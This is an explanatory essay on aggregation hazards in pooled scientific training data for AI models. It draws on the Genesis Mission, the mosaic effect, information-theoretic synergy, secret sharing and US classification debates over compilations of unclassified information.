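# Aggregation hazards: when separately harmless datasets train one scientific AI model

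## Why pooled scientific data raises a new question

An aggregation hazard is a danger posed by a collection of data but by none of its parts alone. Secrecy officials and statisticians have each worked on a version of this problem for decades. It has become pressing because laboratories and governments now train scientific artificial intelligence (AI) models on data from many agencies and fields at once, while the people who approve data for release usually review one dataset at a time. A *source* is one dataset that its owner has reviewed and released separately. A *pool* is several sources used together to train one model.

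Researchers who want data from the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, a large collection of human genetic studies run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), apply to a committee of federal employees. Each request gets its own review, even when one investigator submits two, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). But a model trained on pooled data learns from all of it in one process, and the result can depend on combinations that no committee reviewed.

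Policy documents use the term *mosaic effect* to describe how information can become sensitive when someone combines it with other available information. That someone is usually pictured as an analyst who suspects a connection, but training a model on pooled datasets can combine the information without anyone suspecting one.

### What training leaves in a model

A dataset is an organised collection of records, such as a table that gives the height of high tide at 200 harbours, along with the shape of the coast and seabed at each. If the table is in a database, a user can look up any of those harbours, but the database returns nothing for a harbour outside the table.

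A model is a mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is the process of setting them. The computer feeds in the description of a harbour, compares the model's predicted tide with the recorded one, nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this across the whole table, often many times over. By the end the weights hold a compressed account of how coastline goes with tide, and the model will produce a figure for a harbour nobody ever measured. The figure may be good or bad. Either way, the table did not contain it. (The contrast with a database is not perfectly clean, since models can also reproduce some of their training records word for word.)

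With a pool, the quantity that training shrinks is a sum:

total error = error on source 1 + error on source 2 + … + error on source *n*

One set of weights has to serve every term, so the finished weights do not divide into a portion from the harbour table and a portion from, say, a table of river flows. Deleting the river table after training does not remove its influence on the model. According to the National Academies, it is also hard to determine which features of the training data cause a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, to make a given prediction. For biology, they conclude that nobody can identify in advance the few data points whose removal would stop the risky predictions but preserve the useful ones.

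Developers of the strongest systems usually start from a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. A *scientific foundation model* is trained on broad scientific data, such as genomes, simulations and instrument readings. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further, for a shorter time, on a smaller, specialised dataset. As a result, different organisations add data to the pool at different times. A team may know its own dataset in detail but know very little about the data used to train the foundation model.

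The weights are also a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without having the data. The NIH's All of Us programme gathers health and genetic information from volunteers. According to the National Academies, researchers may build a model inside the programme's closed computing environment but may not take it out, because the programme worries about losing control of the data. This unusually strict rule treats a trained model almost like a copy of the records.

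### The case for pooling

Programmers can improve a chess program without collecting more data because they know all the rules of chess. Scientists don't know all the rules of biology, so the National Academies expect AI tools in biology to keep learning from large datasets. The best evidence for the value of this approach is AlphaFold, a model from the company DeepMind.

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids, the units in its chain. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories around the world have deposited the shapes they worked out since 1971. No single laboratory could have produced this archive. The archive alone was not enough, so AlphaFold also uses separate public databases of protein sequences from many organisms.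 When two positions in a protein tend to change together from species to species, they often touch in the folded shape, and the model uses this pattern to predict the shape. In 2020 its predictions for many proteins came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments, and DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

The US National Science Foundation is putting $100 million into datasets that should do for other fields what the protein archive did for its own, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Academies argue that withholding large amounts of biological data from training would probably hinder research, and they call it impractical because the models' abilities depend on the data.

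NASA (2026) hopes that AI will "reveal new discoveries in data that may have already been studied". The worry about aggregation comes from the same ability. If a model can find things in old data that the people who collected it missed, it may find some that they would not have released.

### The Genesis Mission

The main current case of pooling is the Genesis Mission, a US government programme led by the Department of Energy. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It aims to use federal scientific datasets, described in the order as the world's largest such collection, to train scientific foundation models and to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that test hypotheses and automate research.

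The order requires the Secretary of Energy to set up a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, foundation models for each scientific field, robotic laboratories, and production tools. The platform also includes open, proprietary, and federally curated datasets, along with synthetic data from the department's own simulations. The order gave the Secretary 120 days to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities, and approved companies.

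Much of the engineering is meant to make the platform's resources easier to use together. The American Science Cloud is the part of the platform that serves open science. Its deputy lead, Inder Monga, explains in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) that a fast network already linked the department's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities (large instruments and computing centres open to outside scientists), but researchers faced dozens of different login systems. The cloud adds a common identity system and shared services so that the whole will behave "as a single, coherent system". The first funding round gives 342 organisations access, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The separate logins were a nuisance, but they also happened to make it harder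 to combine data.

Other agencies joined the Genesis Mission in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes what most of them contribute, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* covers the defence contribution.

| Agency | Data | Announced purpose |
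|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Studies that follow the same people's health for years; childhood cancer data | Causes of chronic disease; treatments for rare cancers |
| Veterans Affairs | Electronic health records; genomes from the Million Veteran Program | Earlier detection of disease |
| NASA | More than 150 petabytes from telescopes, orbiters, landers and satellites | Astronomy, space weather, Earth science |
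| Interior | Minerals, water, underground energy, living systems | Conservation and management of resources |
| Agriculture | Plant breeding material | Better crops |
| Defense | Aeronautical, hydrodynamic, acoustic and sensor measurements | Faster engineering design |

Some of these sources, most obviously the veterans' records, are closed to the public, so the mission combines open and controlled data. Individual projects can be ordinary science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes one October award that will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it, with hardier crops as a goal.

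*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a Department of Energy fact sheet of 24 November, reports that after one year the mission had reached 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies taking part. In July, the White House had put the number of agencies at "more than 15". Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, but public money is less certain. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in late November Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and that both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make existing datasets ready for AI, which means that much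 of the pooling has yet to happen.

Some of the resulting models will have open weights, which anyone may download. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative for open-weight scientific foundation models and, with the company Arcee AI, unveiled the first of them, Genesis-Science-1. The department acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, evaluations and audit logs, and leaves it to each institution that runs the model to enforce them. This approach is close to the opposite of the All of Us rule. Open release may well be right for a model whose training data carry no hazard in combination, but somebody has to establish that beforehand, because nobody can recall a downloaded file.

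The mission's data team knows about the problem. Its co-lead, Dana Grisham (2026) of Sandia National Laboratories, presented the team's design in May. Data stay in separate domains, each responsible for its own curation and access controls. Her list of major challenges includes "Mosaic effects, data aggregation", under data security standards, and the need for risk assessment frameworks. The design would also let the platform store its AI agents' reasoning and answers to refine models later, so the agents' output could be added to the pool.

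The published safeguards fit single datasets and single users better than combinations. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises fine-grained access control, licensing, audit trails and a record of where data came from. The order requires outside collaborators to comply with classification, privacy and export rules. It also requires the Secretary to report to the President every year on topics such as the platform's capabilities, the progress of integration and research results, but the listed topics do not include hazards that arise from integration itself. The department may be considering the question internally, but an outsider cannot point to a public procedure for answering it.

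Other countries pool data too. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will let researchers apply to use health records from across the member states, mostly starting in 2029. UK Biobank links genetic, imaging and medical data on about half a million volunteers and shares it with approved researchers worldwide.

### Disclosure and dangerous capability

Pooled data can cause harm by *disclosure*, which means revealing a protected fact about a person, site or programme. It can also give a model a *dangerous capability*, an ability that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Discussions of data risk often treat the two as the same, although they work differently.

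To see how combining data can disclose a secret, suppose some colleagues are planning a surprise party. The restaurant's public booking page shows a table for twelve on Friday at seven. The bakery's order board shows a cake for the same restaurant, with "40" in icing. The staff newsletter announces that one employee turns forty on Friday. Nobody gave the secret away, but anyone who reads all three notices, including the guest of honour, can work it out.

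Pooling datasets can give a model a new capability. For example, a model might be trained on thousands of bread recipes and a table of how much water different flours absorb. A baker asks for a loaf made from a flour that is in the table but in none of the recipes, and the model writes a recipe that works. The model has a skill that neither source would have given it alone, and it has revealed no secret, because there was none to reveal. In baking this is useful, and AlphaFold made the same kind of gain with proteins. If the skill would help someone cause large-scale harm, the same gain is a dangerous capability.

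This difference determines what a reviewer can check. A protected fact exists before the model does, and somebody has already decided to protect it, so an examiner who knows the fact can test whether the model reveals it. There may be no equivalent list of capabilities to test. Someone has to think of a task, set it, and judge how much the model's answer would help a person who meant harm. A model that fails the task can also pass it later, after another team fine-tunes it.

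A safeguard against one harm may also do nothing to prevent the other. *Differential privacy*, for example, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a data holder releases. It hides the individual but deliberately keeps the broad patterns researchers want, and a capability usually comes from those patterns.

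## What it means for a pool to be more dangerous than its parts

To say that a pool is more dangerous than its parts, a reviewer needs some way to score danger. Let h(A) be the score of source A, meaning how much harm someone could do with a model trained on it. For disclosure, h might be the probability that the model reveals a protected fact. For a dangerous capability, it might be the share of test tasks that the model completes. The reviewer also needs a threshold, T, at which the data become too dangerous to release. A pool of two sources has an aggregation hazard when

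h(A) < T and h(B) < T, but h(A with B) ≥ T

The same rule applies to a larger pool, which must score T or higher while every source in it scores below T. If a pool of twelve sources reaches the threshold only because two of them are combined, removing either of those two removes the hazard.

Developers usually start from a foundation model, so h(A) is the score after adding A to the data the model was already trained on, and the starting score, h(neither), is rarely zero. A source that is harmless in one model can therefore push another over the threshold.

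### Accumulation, linkage and interaction

Acceptable sources can make an unacceptable pool by *accumulation*, in which many small contributions of the same kind add up past the threshold. In one evening of poker, a player learns little about how a friend bets. After forty evenings, the player knows that the friend talks more when bluffing, though skipping any one evening would have changed almost nothing.

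*Linkage* means matching records in different sources that concern the same person, place or thing. Suppose a village dog show posts its scores by entry number, and the club newsletter thanks the owners by name and entry number. Anyone who has both lists can work out how each owner's dog scored.

*Interaction* means that two sources together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Take the bread model from the previous section, which learns from a set of recipes and a table of how much water each flour absorbs. Suppose testers ask it for 100 loaves made from unfamiliar flours and count the good ones:

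| Training data | Good loaves out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 5 |
| Recipes only | 20 |
| Flour table only | 10 |
| Both | 70 |

The recipes add 15 loaves to the starting score, and the flour table adds 5. If the effects simply added up, the model with both sources would manage 25 loaves, but it manages 70. The general formula for the excess is

interaction = h(A with B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

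which here gives 70 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 45. The last term is there because h(A) and h(B) both include the starting score, so subtracting them takes it away twice.

A positive value means that a reviewer who measured each source's effect separately and added the results would underestimate the pool's effect. A value of zero means that the sum is correct. A negative value usually means that the sources overlap, as when two cookbooks share many recipes.

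A pool can have an aggregation hazard without any interaction. If each evening of poker adds 10 points and the threshold is 50, the fifth evening crosses it, even though the effects simply add up. A pool can also have a large interaction and stay well below the threshold. Linkage usually does produce an interaction, as when the loser can be identified only by combining the two dog-show lists. The bread model has an interaction without linkage, because no recipe has to match a particular row of the flour table.

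*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in privacy law. It separates cumulative harm, where a problem is visible in any single step, from compositional harm, where every step is lawful and only the whole chain does damage. In the paper's example of compositional harm, a cancer survivor tells a chatbot about a fear of relapse. The chatbot later helps the same person fill in an insurance form and mentions regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software then raises the person's risk rating. The paper sets aside the case of one company combining its own data, so its chain is not quite a pool. But a reviewer who checks each step separately can miss the harm, as can a reviewer who checks each source in a pool separately.

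Epidemiologists use the same formula to test whether two causes of disease do more damage together. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the "interaction contrast". The answer depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) covers both scales. Suppose the four scores are 1 with neither source, 2 with A, 5 with B and 8 with both. Adding the separate increases gives an expected score of 6 for the pair, so the interaction is positive. On the multiplicative scale, A doubles the score and B multiplies it by five, so the expected score is 10 and the interaction is negative. Addition is usually better for reviewing a pool because it counts the extra harm. Either way, the reviewer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

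### Two coins and a secret

In the purest kind of interaction, each source is useless on its own. For example, suppose a secret number is 0 if two fair coin tosses match and 1 if they differ, a rule logicians call *exclusive-or*. Someone who sees only one of the tosses can't guess the number better than chance.

| Coin A | Coin B | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
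| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

Information theory measures knowledge in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Before anyone looks at the coins, the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose someone sees that coin A shows heads. The secret is then 0 if coin B shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. Both are equally likely, so there is still 1 bit of uncertainty, and seeing coin A alone provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. Seeing coin B alone also provides 0 bits, but seeing both coins reveals the secret and so provides 1 bit. If h is the information about the secret, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

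Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, call this *synergistic information*, which the sources provide jointly but none contains alone. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses exclusive-or as its "canonical example". The example shows a problem for data review, because an expert could study coin A for a year and correctly find nothing wrong with it.

Most combinations are less extreme. If the secret is instead 1 only when both coins show heads, a person who sees one coin land tails already knows that the secret is 0. On average, each coin alone gives 0.311 bits, according to *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011). Both together give 0.811 bits, so the interaction adds only 0.189. A careful reviewer of coin A would notice that it reveals something about the secret.

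The formula can also miss synergy when the sources overlap. Suppose the secret has two digits, each 0 or 1. Both sources contain the first digit, and each contains one of two coin flips whose exclusive-or gives the second. Each source alone gives 1 bit and both together give 2, so the formula returns zero. Only the combination reveals the second digit, but the duplicated first digit cancels out that gain in the formula. A measured interaction of zero therefore does not show that a pool is no more dangerous than its parts. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate overlap from synergy, and Gutknecht and colleagues describe "heated disputes" over them.

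Cryptographers deliberately design secrets that can be recovered only by pooling pieces. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely. One of its examples is a company that lets any three executives sign a cheque together, but not any two.

When *k* is 2, the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is y = 7 + 3x, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. The pieces are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two pieces determine the line, and following it back to x = 0 gives 7. One piece isn't enough, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. To make all those heights exactly equally likely, Shamir keeps only the remainders after dividing by a prime number. With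 the prime 11, the pieces become 10, 2 and 5. For a larger *k*, the line becomes a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

The two coins are such a scheme with two pieces, both necessary. If a secret needs six pieces, a reviewer could examine every possible set of five and learn nothing about it. But these schemes depend on numbers chosen at random for the purpose, and nobody designs scientific datasets that way. The mathematics proves that a pool can contain a secret that none of its parts contains, but it doesn't show how often that happens with real data.

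### Closing in on a point

Real sources more often narrow the possibilities a little at a time. Suppose a friend buries a tin of biscuits in a flat park 200 metres square and reveals its distance from various landmarks, correct to within a metre. The tin is 50 metres from the fountain, so it lies in a ring 2 metres wide. It is also 50 metres from an oak that stands 60 metres east of the fountain. The two rings cross in two places, leaving two patches of about 4 square metres each. The tin's distance from a bench well off the line through the fountain and the oak then rules out one patch.

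| Distances known | Area left to search | Information gained | Chance that one 4 m² hole finds the tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 m² | 0 bits | 0.01% |
| One | about 630 m² | 6 bits | 0.6% |
| Two | about 8 m² | 12 bits | about 50% |
| Three | about 4 m² | 13 bits | close to certain |

Measured in bits, the first two distances hardly interact, since each gives 6 bits and the pair gives 12. But each distance alone gives a 0.6% chance of finding the tin, while the pair gives about 50%, so by that measure the interaction is nearly 49 percentage points. I would not call either figure wrong, but a reviewer concerned about someone finding the tin should use the chance of finding it.

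The threshold depends on how much work the digger will do. Someone with time to dig only one hole needs all three distances to be sure of finding the tin, but someone with time for two holes needs only two distances. Similarly, a pool may be safe against a casual user but not against a determined one.

### The aggregation problem and the inference problem

Database designers met these questions in the 1980s, when the US military wanted databases that could hold secret and unclassified records together and show each user only what that user was cleared to see. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 US government survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, distinguishes two problems. The *inference problem* is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The *aggregation problem* is that a collection can need a higher classification than any item in it. The traditional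 example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which is secret as a whole although every entry is unclassified.

In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning divided the aggregation problem into two kinds. In what the survey calls *data association*, different items are sensitive only as a pair, such as an employee's name and salary. In *cardinal aggregation*, records of the same kind are sensitive because there are so many of them, as in the directory. These kinds correspond roughly to linkage and accumulation.

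A database designer can address data association by putting names in one table and salaries in another, and restricting access to a third table that connects them. This protection is fragile, as Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel showed at a 1991 workshop whose papers appear in Burns (1993), *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. In their example, a designer adds each employee's start date to the salary table, since start dates are not secret. Colleagues often know when somebody joined, so the date identifies that person almost as well as a name would, and they can look up the salary. Putting the dates in the table of names would have avoided the problem.

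Cardinal aggregation is harder to control. Ashby and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 records in which any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The designer could divide it into ten blocks of 100 and let each user see three. But some users will legitimately need a record in a fourth block, and users can share what they have seen. Administrators could instead search the access logs for people who collect too much, but a patient collector can go slowly enough to escape notice. Restricting access to the whole database works, but it also hides many harmless records.

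Some researchers thought that rules based on size were unsound. At the 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby reported that the classification guides for some army systems classified sets of more than five records as secret and left smaller sets unclassified. Some participants replied that the rules should protect what a reader could infer from the records, not the set itself. The definition of an aggregation hazard follows their view, because h measures what someone can learn or do with a collection, regardless of its size.

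The workshop papers also describe a leak that Sushil Jajodia thought officials might tolerate. The amount of fuel a plane needs is a clue to its secret destination. But if many destinations require the same amount, the clue is weak, and accepting the leak may be better than giving everyone who fuels planes a secret clearance. A sensible threshold is therefore often above zero.

The most persistent difficulty was outside knowledge. Jajodia wrote that it is impossible to determine precisely what a user "knows". Many researchers therefore made a *closed-world assumption*, considering only inferences from some facts in the database to others. The start-date example breaks that assumption because the colleague's memory is not in any table. Foundation models make the difficulty worse because their earlier training supplies so much outside knowledge.

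Government policy later took up the same worry under the name "mosaic effect". *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013), a White House memorandum, applied the term to the risk of identifying someone and to threats to other interests, such as security. It required agencies to consider other public data, "in any medium and from any source", before they released anything potentially sensitive. It also warned that harmless data can become personal data later, when someone else publishes information that could be combined with it to identify a person. The Office of Management and Budget replaced the memorandum in January 2025.

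The mosaic effect is a good description of linkage, and of disclosure generally, but it fits dangerous capabilities less well.

### Lookalikes

A pool can be dangerous without having an aggregation hazard. One source may contain a sensitive item that somebody overlooked, such as a safe's combination written in the margin of a scanned cookbook. That book would be dangerous even without the others in the pool, and the remedy is to check it properly.

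This is less simple when an item's meaning depends on a label stored elsewhere. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, gives the example of the number 17.3, which is not secret until someone connects it with the yield of an imaginary anti-matter weapon. Participants at the workshop she was summarising concluded that designers need to know what makes an item secret before they can protect it. The hazard comes from linkage if the number and its label are in separate sources, but if both are in the same source, a reviewer has missed something.

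Pooling can also increase the risk from data that were already too risky. If one neighbour's diary is too indiscreet to publish, publishing three neighbours' diaries is worse, but the first was already over the threshold. This differs from accumulation, where every source would have passed on its own.

Finally, a pool may only save people time. A website that gathers fifty public bus timetables contains only what a patient person could have collected. Saving time can matter, because a task that takes an afternoon attracts more people than one that takes a year. The dozens of separate logins that the American Science Cloud is replacing were an obstacle of this kind. But if effort was the only protection, the danger already existed in the available sources, and keeping those sources out of one pool would not remove it.

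### The argument for reviewing pools

The case for reviewing pools as well as individual sources rests on five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. *Data owners clear data one source at a time.* The main objection is that agencies have had instructions to consider other public data since at least 2013.
2. *A pool can support an inference that no source supports.* The coins prove that this is possible, but real sources usually give away a little individually, so a careful reviewer might see the warning signs.
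3. *Training draws that inference, or produces a tool that can draw it.* Against this, a model learns general patterns, and a connection between two particular records may leave no usable trace in its weights.
4. *The result matters, and people cannot already get it.* If the sources are public, a capable person can combine them without the model.
5. *A review could catch the problem at an acceptable cost.* The number of combinations grows very quickly: 20 sources make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

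The objection to the first premise only partly succeeds. Under the 2013 memorandum, agencies had to compare their data with what was public. But a pool such as the Genesis Mission's can also include another agency's controlled data, which that comparison would miss.

The rules for handling data have a related gap. Those for US intelligence agencies assume that information comes in separate records that officials can tag, search and delete. Guidance from November 2024 applies these rules to agencies that fine-tune a model on covered data, but Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the rules make no sense for a model's weights.

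Feldman also supports the objection to the third premise, stressing that models learn patterns and do not store records. Feldman accepts that models sometimes repeat passages from training data, but considers the risk increasingly manageable with differential privacy, output filters and testing. Those safeguards work best when the developer knows what to protect. A filter can block anything that looks like a telephone number, but a filter for a conclusion nobody has drawn yet is much harder to write.

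The fifth premise is stronger than the count of combinations suggests. A developer trains on one pool and can test the resulting model directly, without testing a million alternatives. The smaller combinations matter mainly when the model fails and someone has to find out why. Developers could also set limits in advance on which kinds of data they train on together, an approach that *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) recommends for privacy. Such limits are easy to apply, but they can also block useful research by excluding harmless combinations.

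The third premise is the hardest to judge by reasoning alone. A person who holds both coins still has to compare them, and whether training makes a model do the equivalent has to be tested by experiment.

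## How governments decide whether a collection of unclassified facts is secret

Since at least the 1950s, officials who guard government secrets have faced a version of the two-coins problem, in which they must decide whether a folder can be secret when every page in it is harmless. They have never entirely agreed, and much of the disagreement is about the remedy. If several harmless sources reveal a secret together, the government can restrict the collection, or it can restrict some of the sources instead.

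### The American rule

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the system that US agencies still use to *classify* information, which means to mark it as a national secret and limit who may see it. Under Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a *compilation*, or collection of existing items, even if each item is unclassified. The compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that qualifies as secret under the order and that the individual items do not already reveal.

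To be classified, information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also concern one of eight subjects, which include military plans, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific matters relating to national security. An authorised official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Ordinary damage makes information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, it stays unclassified.

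Suppose the surprise party from the first section were a state secret. A folder of all three public notices would meet both conditions, because the notices reveal who the party is for only when read together. A collection of twenty restaurants' menus might be useful, but it wouldn't qualify because it reveals nothing that the individual menus don't.

Size alone does not make a collection secret either. An intelligence agency's telephone directory is secret only if the whole list reveals something, such as how many people work there. This rule is consistent with the view of researchers who, in 1991, wanted to protect what a reader could infer from a set of records rather than the set itself.

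Classification officers also use the word *association* in a narrower sense. Classification by association means hiding an item because of what it is connected with. Suppose a drinks company is developing a secret recipe. A supplier's invoice for vanilla is unremarkable, but if a clerk writes "for the new recipe" on it, the invoice reveals an ingredient and the company should hide it. The company would be classifying by compilation if it hid a binder of 200 ordinary invoices, none with a note, because someone who read them all might work out the recipe.

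Classification by association is an old and widely accepted practice, but officials still argue about classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) blurs the two because a compilation must reveal an association to be classified under it. Training makes the distinction harder to apply, because a database designer can restrict access to the table that connects names with salaries, but if a model infers the connection, there is no separate table to restrict.

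### Quist's case against secret compilations

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, argued against classifying compilations of unclassified facts. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) proposed that a compilation should be unclassified if every item in it, including its context, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He argued that secrecy costs money and that people stop respecting it when they see officials classify information anyone could find out.

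His main argument starts from what classification officers call the *keystone principle*. Under Department of Energy rules, nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If a secret photograph were cut into jigsaw pieces, at least one important piece would have to stay secret, or anyone could collect them all and rebuild the picture. So if all the pieces really are unclassified, putting them together can't reveal a secret. If it does, one of the pieces was wrongly left unclassified and should be classified.

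The keystone principle tells officials how they should divide a secret they already know about, but it doesn't show that they have done so. Quist's conclusion holds only because he counts every failure as a mistake. In the two-coin example, neither coin reveals anything alone, yet the principle requires somebody to withhold one, without settling which. If the coins belong to different agencies, each agency can reasonably expect the other to withhold its coin. Neither will act if nobody has noticed that the coins together determine a secret.

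Quist also made an arithmetic argument. If the damage from releasing one Confidential item counts as 1, the damage from releasing an unclassified item counts as 0, because unclassified items do no damage by definition. The total for any number of unclassified items is therefore also 0.

The weakness is the assumption that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, which ignores how items interact. Releasing both coins reveals the secret, even though releasing either one alone does no damage.

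Scoring each unclassified item as zero damage is doubtful even if the items don't interact. Officials must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, so some unclassified items probably do a little damage. If 100 items each do a hundredth of the damage of one Confidential item, together they do as much damage as that item, but an official who rounds each one down to zero before adding will get a total of zero.

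Quist accepted this kind of addition for information that was already classified. If a Confidential item counts as 1 and a Secret item as 100, 100 different Confidential items ought to make a Secret compilation. He thought this was sound in theory but unworkable in practice, because an employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 such items and another with 50 different ones, and would then know something Secret without having done anything wrong.

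In a footnote, he also noted an exception to his own arithmetic. Some officials weigh the risk of releasing an item against the benefit, and risks can add up when benefits don't. Suppose a magician considers publishing ten photographs of her stage equipment. Each carries a risk of 1, because a rival might learn something from it. Any one of them would satisfy her fans, a benefit of 3, and more photographs would add nothing. Judged alone, each photograph has a benefit greater than its risk, but all ten together carry a risk of 10 for the same benefit of 3. This seems a realistic danger for scientific data, where several sources may serve much the same research purpose and each adds its own risk.

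The argument against classifying compilations that holds up best today is that it is futile. An adversary who can obtain every item can make the same compilation, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a later version of the report that Quist published as a book chapter, cites a 1956 Pentagon committee that reached a similar view. The committee, led by former Assistant Secretary of Defense Charles Coolidge, called classifying such compilations an "attempt to do the impossible".

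Whether it is impossible depends on what "unclassified" means. Quist treated unclassified items as things an adversary could get. Many are, but agencies must still protect a large category called *controlled unclassified information*. Veterans' health records, for example, are not national secrets, but the public cannot download them. A pool that includes controlled sources can reveal things that outsiders could not work out. If all the sources are public, Quist's point is much stronger, because another country could train a similar model whatever the US government did with its own.

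### How many records to hold back

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme after the Second World War, gave conflicting advice on classifying compilations. In 1950 it told a contractor to give a file Top Secret protection if someone could combine the Secret documents in it to estimate something Top Secret. Quist thought this improper. In 1958 the commission wrote in its classification bulletin that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified, a position Quist later defended.

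A 1959 bulletin was more helpful because it explained how the danger arises. Records that look harmless individually can reveal a secret through association, or by adding up to "a significant quantity or rate". A year of shipping records, for example, would show how much material a plant produced, even if each record showed only a trivial amount. The commission responded by classifying enough of the individual records that nobody could collect a revealing number of the rest.

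The number of records a government must withhold depends on how many it takes to reveal the secret. Suppose a bakery receives 52 weekly deliveries of flour and wants to hide how much it uses in a year. If any *k* of the delivery notes would give a good enough estimate, the bakery can leave at most *k* − 1 of them public and must hide the other 53 − *k*.

| Notes that give away the annual total | Notes the bakery must hide |
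|---|---|
| All 52 | 1 |
| Any 40 | 13 |
| Any 10 | 43 |
| Any 2 | 51 |

If a secret depends on every piece, like the two coins, hiding one piece is enough. But regular deliveries resemble one another, so a few notes might give a fair estimate of the year's deliveries, and the bakery would have to hide nearly all the notes. The commission's method therefore requires hiding the least for the secrets that are hardest to notice, and much more when many similar facts add up to a secret.

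Somebody also has to choose *k*. Quist's chapter repeats a puzzle that E. Smith published in a journal for classification officers in 1982. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret. Is a list of 23 secret? What about 498, or 499? The same problem arose in some real guides for communications security equipment, which left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified a "substantially complete" list for a facility. Quist asked whether that meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. Employees had to decide this themselves to apply the guides, although they had no authority to make new classification decisions.

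The puzzle is a good objection to vague guidance but a weaker one to thresholds, because the lack of a natural line between 1 and 500 doesn't make the full list as harmless as a single entry. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but drivers can follow them because they are numbers. An agency could likewise choose a number in advance, preferably based on what someone could learn from a list of that length.

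The 1959 answer has another limit that matters more for pooled training. It works if one organisation holds all the records and can decide which to withhold. When the records come from several agencies, each may hold too few to cause concern, and the commission's bulletin gives no method for deciding what each should withhold.

### Clerks, experts and trained models

Quist's chapter makes an exception for compilations to which an expert adds substantive content. A clerk can turn public maps into a table of distances between cities, but the editors of a chemical handbook have to judge which measurements are reliable, and a scientific review adds an expert's criticism to the published results. Officials may classify such a compilation if the addition is secret, or becomes secret in combination with the original material, even though the original material stays unclassified.

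Quist refused a similar exception for compilations that merely take a lot of work. One purpose of secrecy is to make adversaries spend their own time and money, and Manhattan Project officials had used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline when they considered what to declassify. But he argued that this principle applied to work that needed scientific skill, and pointed out that most US courts also refused copyright protection to compilations whose only merit was the labour behind them.

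An adversary might not care about the distinction, since the clerical work would take a year either way. But computers have made his conclusion look better. If a government relies on the tedium of compiling a collection to protect it, that protection weakens every time software improves.

Under Quist's approach, most of the burden falls on the official who first reviews each item. That official must assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information the government has already released. The review would then catch many combinations before they happened. The standard is demanding, but it doesn't account for information that is released later or held in another agency's controlled files.

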